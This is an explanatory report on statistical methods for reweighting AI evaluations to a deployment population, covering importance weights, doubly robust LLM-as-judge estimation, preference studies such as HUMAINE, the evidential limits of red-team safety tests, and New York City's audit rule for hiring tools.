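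The paper's death rates for six age groups also allow a comparison with direct standardization. Applying the source's rates to the target's age shares gives 20.6%, an error of 3.0 points. Standardizing by age alone corrects about 70% of the difference, and importance weights on ten characteristics do only slightly better. The source had higher death rates than the target in every age group, so the rates by age were not stable. The multicalibrated model did much better overall, but it predicted almost twice the actual rate for people aged 18 to 24, which would matter if each group's rate had to stay under a cap.

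In a second experiment, on voting, Kim and colleagues made the shift more and more extreme. The importance-weighted estimates stayed nearly unbiased but varied widely, and trimming the largest weights made the estimates steadier but less accurate. One multicalibrated model did well throughout, but another, which used decision trees to search for calibration violations, had large errors when the true weights followed a smooth formula.

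The collection of weight functions must therefore include a close approximation of the actual shift. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) prove more general versions of the theorem with the same requirement. In their simulations, correcting a model hardly reduced its bias within demographic groups if neither the model nor the correction could use group membership. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach from averages to individual predictions and their uncertainty. A developer who publishes such a model for unknown customers relies on a collection of shifts chosen in advance, and can't tell from source data whether a customer's shift belongs to it.

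### Doubly robust estimation

A developer can also combine a prediction model with importance weights so that each corrects the other's errors. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to estimate how people in a target population would rate an AI system's output, for example for safety. Human ratings are available only for the source population, but both populations have persona ratings, which come from a language model instructed to answer as a person with given characteristics.

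Their estimate of the average target rating is

estimate = (1/N_t) Σ μ(Wᵢ, Ŷᵢ) + (1/N_s) Σ α(Wⱼ) × (Yⱼ − μ(Wⱼ, Ŷⱼ))

W describes the rater and the content, Y is the human rating, Ŷ is the persona rating, and μ is a model that predicts the human rating. The weight α is the importance weight divided by the probability that the rater completes the rating, and it is zero if the rater did not complete it. The first sum, over N_t target cases, is the model's prediction for the target. The second, over N_s source cases, corrects that prediction by the model's weighted average error in the source.

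For the invented assistant, suppose a model predicts unsafe-answer rates of 1%, 1% and 2% for the three age groups, when the true rates are 0.5%, 1% and 4%. It then predicts 1.4% for the target. With the correct weights, the second sum adds 0.7 points and gives the true 2.1%. If the model were right and the weights wrong, the second sum would be about zero and the estimate would again be right.

If both the weights and the model are wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of their errors. With weights based on age shares of 30%, 40% and 30%, the combined estimate is 1.85%, compared with 1.75% from the weights alone and 1.4% from the model alone. The method's confidence intervals are valid in large samples if the product of the two errors shrinks faster than 1/√N_t, so neither the weights nor the model has to be very accurate by itself.

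The weights are hard to estimate for text. Guerdan and colleagues avoid dividing one uncertain estimate by another by learning the ratio β directly. They choose the function β that minimizes

source average of C × β(W)² − 2 × target average of β(W)

where C is 1 for a completed rating and 0 otherwise. At each value of W, this amounts to minimizing πβ² − 2ωβ, where π is the probability of completion and ω is the importance weight. The minimum is at β = ω/π, the ratio they need. They call this a Riesz loss, and their theory generalizes an approach that *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Covariate Shifts* (2023) applied to the effect of minimum wages on youth unemployment.

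Guerdan and colleagues ran simulations on three datasets. The first was fully synthetic. The second used 1,000 real conversations from PRISM, with GPT-5 ratings of helpfulness standing in for human ones. The third used 300 conversations from DICES, each with 25 human ratings of harm. The simulations varied the size of the shift, the share of missing ratings and the quality of the persona ratings, with 40 trials per setting. The table shows how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true average. PPI++ and RePPI combine human and model ratings and assume that the source and target are alike.

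| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of source ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Importance weights only | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Persona ratings only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prediction model only | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, separate estimates | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, Riesz loss | **100%** | **93%** | **86%** |

The Riesz version was clearly the best, but on the only dataset with real human ratings, its intervals missed the true average 14% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Weights alone gave an average error of 25 points on a 100-point scale on PRISM, which is too large to be useful. Better persona ratings improved coverage, but on DICES, real language models' ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.43 for GPT-5).

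The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same output alike in both populations. This is the covariate shift assumption again, and double robustness gives no protection if it is false. A developer who used these intervals for a certificate should treat their 95% coverage as approximate.

### Shrinking the weights when samples are small

If large weights make estimates unstable, smaller weights might be better even though they are wrong. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, study this for training a model when only group shares change. With two groups, let λ be the weight given to group 1 in training, π_s its source share and π_t its target share. Their bound on the model's extra error in the target is

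a × (λ − π_t)² + v × ( λ²/n₁ + (1 − λ)²/n₀ )

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of training cases in the two groups, and a and v are constants. The first term is the cost of training for the wrong population, and the second is the cost of relying on few cases. The bound is lowest at

λ = (1 − γ) × π_t + γ × π_s

where γ is between 0 and 1. It is larger when a group has few cases or when the two groups need similar models. With enough data it goes to zero, which gives the full importance weights.

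Shrinking the importance weights brings small gains. In an extreme test on the Adult census data, women made up half of the target but only 1% of the 500 training cases, or about five people. Accuracy was 81.3% with full weights, 82.3% with shrunken weights and 82.1% with no weights, so shrinking mostly undid the harm from full weighting.

Asiaee and Aryan also argue that a mismatch in group shares can make a fairness constraint seem to improve accuracy. In one experiment with 1,000 cases, a model with the constraint was 1.4 points more accurate than an unweighted model but 1.3 points less accurate than one with shrunken weights. The argument is plausible, but the size of the effect is doubtful. The unweighted model was only 74.8% accurate, while a similar model reached 82.3% in the extreme test, which had as many cases and a worse mismatch.

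Shrinking the weights toward 1 can invalidate a certificate. Moving the assistant's weights halfway toward 1 changes them from 0.4, 1 and 4 to 0.7, 1 and 2.5. The predicted rate falls to about 1.6%, with a 95% upper bound of about 1.9%, which is below the true target rate of 2.1%. A developer can train a model with shrunken weights but should certify it with the full ones.

### Comparing the methods

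| Method | What must stay the same | Data needed from the target | Variance | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct standardization | Each group's rate | Group shares | High if a group is rare in the source and common in the target | The mix of people or questions within a group changes |
| Feature weights | Outcomes, given the features | A sample of inputs | Very high if a few weights are large | An important feature is unrecorded, or the source lacks some kinds of case |
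| Label weights | Features, given the label | Label shares, or inputs to estimate them from | High if a label is rare in the source | Cases with the same label look different in the target |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Outcomes given the features, for feature weights | A sample of inputs, or group shares if only those change | Coverage varies more as the effective sample size falls | The weights are wrong, or users take average coverage for a guarantee about one calibration set |
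| Universal adaptability | Outcomes, given the features | Inputs, but only when making the estimate | Usually lower than with feature weights | The shift is outside the chosen collection |
| Doubly robust estimation | Outcomes, given the features | A sample of inputs | Lower than with weights alone in the simulations | The prediction model and the weights are both poor |
| Shrunken group weights | Features and labels, given the group | Group shares | Lower than with full weights | The estimate is biased toward the source |

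## Can evaluations of language models be reweighted to the people who use them?

An evaluator has to decide what the groups are before reweighting an evaluation of a language model. An evaluation can sample three populations: the people who use the model, the requests they send, and the raters who judge the answers.

### Users, requests and raters

Suppose the share of an assistant's answers that raters judge unsafe depends on the topic and on the rater's age.

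| | Younger raters | Older raters |
|---|---|---|
| Medication questions | 4% | 8% |
| Other questions | 1% | 2% |

In the test, half the questions are about medication and three quarters of the raters are younger, so the overall rate is 3.1%. If only 10% of real questions are about medication, reweighting the questions lowers the rate to 1.6%. Also reweighting the raters, so that half are older, raises it to just under 2%. Under a 1.8% cap, the assistant would pass after the first correction but fail after both. The users' ages also matter, apart from the raters' ages, if older users ask different questions or if the same answer is riskier for them.

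A developer can look up the share of each kind of question in a service's logs, but what share of raters should come from each group is partly a matter of judgment. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One said that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what counts as harm, and had held repeated training sessions to bring raters closer to agreement. Another considered safety subjective, citing stereotypes that differ between cultures.

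If raters disagree because some of them make mistakes, reweighting them by age only changes the mix of errors, and the remedy is to train the raters better. If they disagree because their values differ, the weights determine whose views count. Weighting raters to match the users makes sense for judging offensive stereotypes but not drug advice, because the safety of drug advice doesn't depend on what most users think. The doubly robust method of Guerdan and colleagues can reweight raters, but someone still has to choose the target population.

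### HUMAINE

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) reweighted people's preferences among language models to census data. In their study, called HUMAINE, 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. The researchers recruited from 22 overlapping strata: three age bands, four ethnic groups and three or five political groups in each country.

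Each participant chose a topic and talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns. The participant then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and for each of four qualities, including "Trust, Ethics & Safety".

The statistical model gives each language model a skill score, plus an adjustment for every age, ethnic and political group. For a given participant, the advantage of one model over another is

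η = difference in skill + (1/√3) × difference in the participant's three adjustments, added together

and the chances of a win and a tie are

P(win) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)  P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

where a larger ν means more ties. As in multilevel post-stratification, the method pulls adjustments toward zero unless the data show consistent differences between groups. It then averages each model's adjustments using census shares as weights.

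In an invented example, two models have the same skill, but the first has an adjustment of +0.3 for users under 35, zero for users aged 35 to 54, and −0.3 for users aged 55 or over. On a service where those groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of users, the first model's average adjustment is +0.15. With about 10% ties, it would win 49% of comparisons with the second model and lose 41%. On a service with the young and old shares swapped, it would win 41% and lose 49%, so the same votes would support choosing the second model instead.

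#### Whose shares?

Census weights can be used to estimate which model the public would prefer, but a product's users may be much younger than the public. *HUMAINE*, Prolific's account of its own project, criticizes leaderboards on which anyone can vote because they probably have too many tech-savvy voters. That criticism is fair if the target is the general population, but users of a coding assistant may resemble those voters more than they resemble the public. A developer should therefore weight each group by its share of the product's users instead of its share of the census.

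The political weights have another problem. Neither country's census asks about party support, and Petrova and colleagues name no source for those shares.

They also apply the weights for age, ethnicity and politics separately. This works if the three effects add up, because the average then depends only on the overall share of each age, ethnic and political group. If the effects interact, the developer needs the share of each combination, such as older Hispanic users. Petrova and colleagues checked for interactions using tie rates. Interactions explained 7% of the variation across combinations of age and politics in the United States, but 50% across combinations of politics and ethnicity in Britain. Part of that 50% is probably chance, because some British combinations had few observations. There were only 26 for Black supporters of Reform UK, and a tie rate of 10% measured on 26 comparisons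 has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

#### What the preferences show

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

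Chance also changes ranks, especially among the many lower-ranked models that the study could not tell apart. But the strata had similar numbers of comparisons, so chance can't easily explain why the shift by age was about twice as large as the other two. The practical importance is less clear. Prolific said of the first release, which had 27 models, that demographic differences were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. Age matters more for a developer who is choosing among the models below first place or whose users are mostly young.

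All three authors work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and sells access to such samples. They have a commercial interest in concluding that these samples matter, although they released the data for others to check. People who sign up for paid online studies may also be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, and census weights cannot correct for that. Prolific adds new models as they come out, so the finding about age may last longer than the ranking.

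#### Why this is not a safety certificate

People rated 65% of comparisons as ties on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% as ties when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be about equally safe, or that open conversation rarely gives people anything to judge safety by. Prolific adds that the question may not have applied to many conversations. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, on subjects such as health, sports and cooking.

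A tie can mean that both answers were safe or that both were dangerous. The overall score is also relative, since it is a model's expected total points from one matchup with each of the other models. With 28 models, the average score is 13.5 however good or bad they are. If every model became twice as likely to give harmful advice, the scores might not change. A behavioral guarantee requires the rate of a defined behavior, and reweighting preferences cannot provide that rate.

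### Ranking models when groups disagree

A developer who doesn't know what share of users belongs to each group could look for a way of choosing models that does reasonably well with any mix of groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one way to do this. A lottery here is a set of probabilities for choosing a model at random, and a maximal lottery wins at least half the time, on average, against any single model.

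A maximal lottery, unlike a ranking, can handle preferences that form a cycle. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three models and two groups, shown here as win rates.

| | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against model 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 2 against model 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 1 against model 3 | 80% | 20% |

If 55% of voters speak English, model 1 beats both others in the combined votes, so the maximal lottery always chooses it. If 45% of voters speak English, model 3 narrowly beats model 1. The lottery then chooses models 1 and 3 a little under 48% of the time each, and model 2 about 5% of the time. An ordinary maximal lottery depends on fixed group weights, as HUMAINE's ranking does, and a small change in those weights can change the result sharply.

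Khalaf and colleagues instead propose a robust lottery, which maximizes the win rate under the worst group mix within a chosen radius. The radius is the share of the population that may move between groups. A radius of zero gives the ordinary maximal lottery. At a radius of one, any mix is possible, so the lottery has to do well in every group, just as a cap that holds for every composition must hold in every group.

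In the example, the robust lottery with a radius of one chooses model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third. It wins at least 40% of comparisons against any model in either group, whereas model 1 alone would win only 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers. The lottery includes model 2 because it beats model 3, even though it loses to model 1 in both groups.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on votes from LMArena, a public leaderboard, with groups defined by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a radius of one, the robust lottery spread its choices over four models, which raised the win rate in the worst-served language groups and modestly lowered it in the best-served ones. A second test used HUMAINE's data divided by ethnic group, though age groups would have been a harder test because they disagreed much more.

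The paper also gives a formula for a radius that covers sampling error in the group shares. For four groups and 10,000 votes, the radius is about 0.05 at 95% confidence. The formula assumes that each group's preferences are known exactly and that the votes come from the right population, so the radius doesn't cover a move to a new product. A service that knows each user's language may not need a lottery, because it can give each language group the model it likes best. A lottery guarantees a win rate against other models, which, like HUMAINE's scores, provides little evidence about safety.

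### Do safety tests have a population to weight to?

A safety test can count unsafe answers directly. The difficulty is connecting its prompts to the conversations people will have.

#### Kaur's linking assumption

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a test supports a claim about deployment only if its prompts represent deployment. Without an assumption that links the two, a perfect result puts no limit on the rate of harm in use. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of request, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the prompts the test draws from but 90% of real use. A test of 520 prompts has a 95% chance of including no such request and finding no harm, although the rate of harm in use is 90%.

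This is an extreme form of the overlap problem in importance weighting. The correct weight for such a request would be 9,000, but there would usually be no case to apply it to.

Kaur also measured how much two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 among themselves but about 0.06 against the real queries. This evidence is weaker than the logical argument because a set of harmful requests should differ from ordinary traffic. Kaur also acknowledges that the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

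#### Open-ended conversation

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that open-ended conversation may have no distribution of inputs that an evaluator can justify using. An evaluator can always assign a probability to every possible input, but that doesn't show that future conversations will follow those probabilities. What a user types next depends on the model's last answer, the interface and the task. They conclude that a benchmark average cannot serve as a guarantee when nobody can justify assuming that future conversations will follow the chosen distribution.

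The argument is convincing about future use but less so about the recent past. A random sample of last month's conversations supports an ordinary confidence bound for that month and that model. If the developer then replaces the model, the opening messages can be reused, but the later ones were replies to the old model's answers. HUMAINE had a small version of this problem. Each message went to both models, so participants, unlike ordinary users, were replying to two answers at once.

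Mukundan and colleagues accept that a bounded workflow may have a distribution worth estimating. One plausible case is a pharmacy assistant that handles only refills, opening hours and side effects. Its developer can count each kind of request every week, reweight the test results and notice when the shares change. The industry developers Li and colleagues interviewed already rely on user logs, feedback and red-teaming instead of published benchmarks, though five interviews are too few to show how common this is.

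Logs help only if they record use as well as failures. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about self-driving cars. US crash reports count incidents without the miles driven, so a company with more cars on the road can look more dangerous than it is. Similarly, a developer can calculate the complaint rate among older users only if it also knows how many conversations they had.

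#### Why red-team prompts have no natural weights

Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave. They write prompts they expect to work, and often adapt each one to the model's previous answer. Nobody knows how likely this process was to produce a particular prompt, so the evaluator can't calculate an importance weight for it. The probability that a real user will send a similar prompt is usually unknown too.

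Reweighting by topic doesn't correct an evaluation whose prompts are harder than the ones users send on the same topic. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study in which doctors red-teamed four public chatbots with 222 medical questions and judged 5% to 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. They note that the study doesn't estimate how often unsafe answers occur in routine use. Suppose 5% of an assistant's traffic is medical and 10% of red-team medical prompts get unsafe answers. Multiplying the two suggests that medical questions add 0.5 percentage points to the overall rate of unsafe answers. But if only one real medical question in 50 is as difficult as the red-team prompts, and the rest get safe answers, medical questions add only 0.01 points.

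Red-teaming can still provide strong evidence of another kind. Kaur compares how often a procedure would find harm in a dangerous model and in an acceptable one. If it finds harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a campaign that finds nothing cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the figures are 90% and 85%, the same result cuts the odds by only a third. These rates are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure the rate for dangerous models on a model known to be dangerous. A whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer.

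Even with fixed prompts, the unit of measurement can be unclear. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful output for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card did not include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Because the published figure counts prompts, it cannot be converted into the rate of harmful responses that users would experience.

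#### Rare harms and empty groups

If a test finds no harm in any group, the standardized rate is zero with any weights, but its upper bound still depends on the target population. Finding no harm in 520 prompts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% for a population with the same mix of groups as the test. If those prompts were split evenly among 22 groups, the number of strata in HUMAINE, each group would get about 24 prompts and have an upper bound of about 12%. If one of those groups made up 40% of the target population, the overall rate in that population could be almost 5%, and the test would still have about a 5% chance of finding no harm.

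Estimates of each group's harm rate improve slowly as the test grows. With a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a test of 10,000 prompts would find about ten incidents, and about 14 of the 22 groups would have none. A multilevel model could estimate rates for those groups, but only by assuming that they resemble the others.

Kaur calculates that an evaluation needs about 3,000 prompts to have less than a 5% chance of missing a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. Meeting that standard separately in 22 groups would take about 66,000 prompts, or about 660,000 if the harm occurs once in 10,000. These calculations treat prompts as independent, but benchmarks often contain many variants of the same template. Even a modest correlation within sets of ten variants can almost halve the effective number of prompts.

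### Other employers' data in New York City

Tools that screen job applicants have a much narrower task than a chatbot. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the city lets employers rely on evidence from other employers' applicants. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the country.

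Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the audit must be no more than a year old. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one. This is the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, but the audit has no pass mark. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance says that employers don't have to act on the result.

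An audit normally has to use historical data, meaning data from actual use of the tool. The data may come from several employers, but an employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' data only if it has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. An audit may use test data instead only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result.

| Employer | Audit using other employers' data | Audit using test data |
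|---|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | Allowed | Allowed |
| Has used it, but has too few data | Allowed if it gives the auditor its own data | Allowed |
| Has used it and has enough data | Allowed if it gives the auditor its own data | Not allowed |

The rule has no step for reweighting the pooled data to match the employer's applicants. An employer using the tool for the first time therefore has to assume that the ratios between categories will be the same among its applicants as in the pool. A different share of women does not change the ratio by itself, but the ratio can change if the women apply for different jobs, have different qualifications or face a different cutoff.

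Pooling can also distort the ratio. In this invented example, two employers use the same tool.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Employer 2 | 160 of 800 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Pooled | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 390 of 1,000 (39%) | **1.39** |

Both employers select women at three quarters of the men's rate, but the pooled audit would show men at a disadvantage. A third employer that relied on it would expect the disadvantage to fall on the wrong sex. Weighting the two employers equally for both sexes gives selection rates of 40% for men and 30% for women, which restores the ratio of 0.75. The auditor could do this with the same data, but the rule doesn't require it.

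For tools that give scores, the ratio depends directly on group composition. The auditor calculates the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample, which changes with the mix of applicants. Suppose one group's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and another's from 0 to 50. If the second group is 20% of the sample, the median is about 42 and the ratio is 0.29. If it is 80%, the median is about 28 and the ratio is 0.62, although neither group's scores have changed. An employer whose applicants differ from the pool should therefore recalculate the median for its own mix.

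Auditors may also leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the audit's data, though they must still publish the number of people in it and its selection or scoring rate. The 2% threshold applies to the pooled data, so an omitted category could make up a tenth of one employer's applicants.

Because the employer must contribute data, later audits include its own applicants. But the rule sets no minimum share for them, and 500 applicants in a pool of 50,000 would hardly affect the result. Outside checks have also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews.
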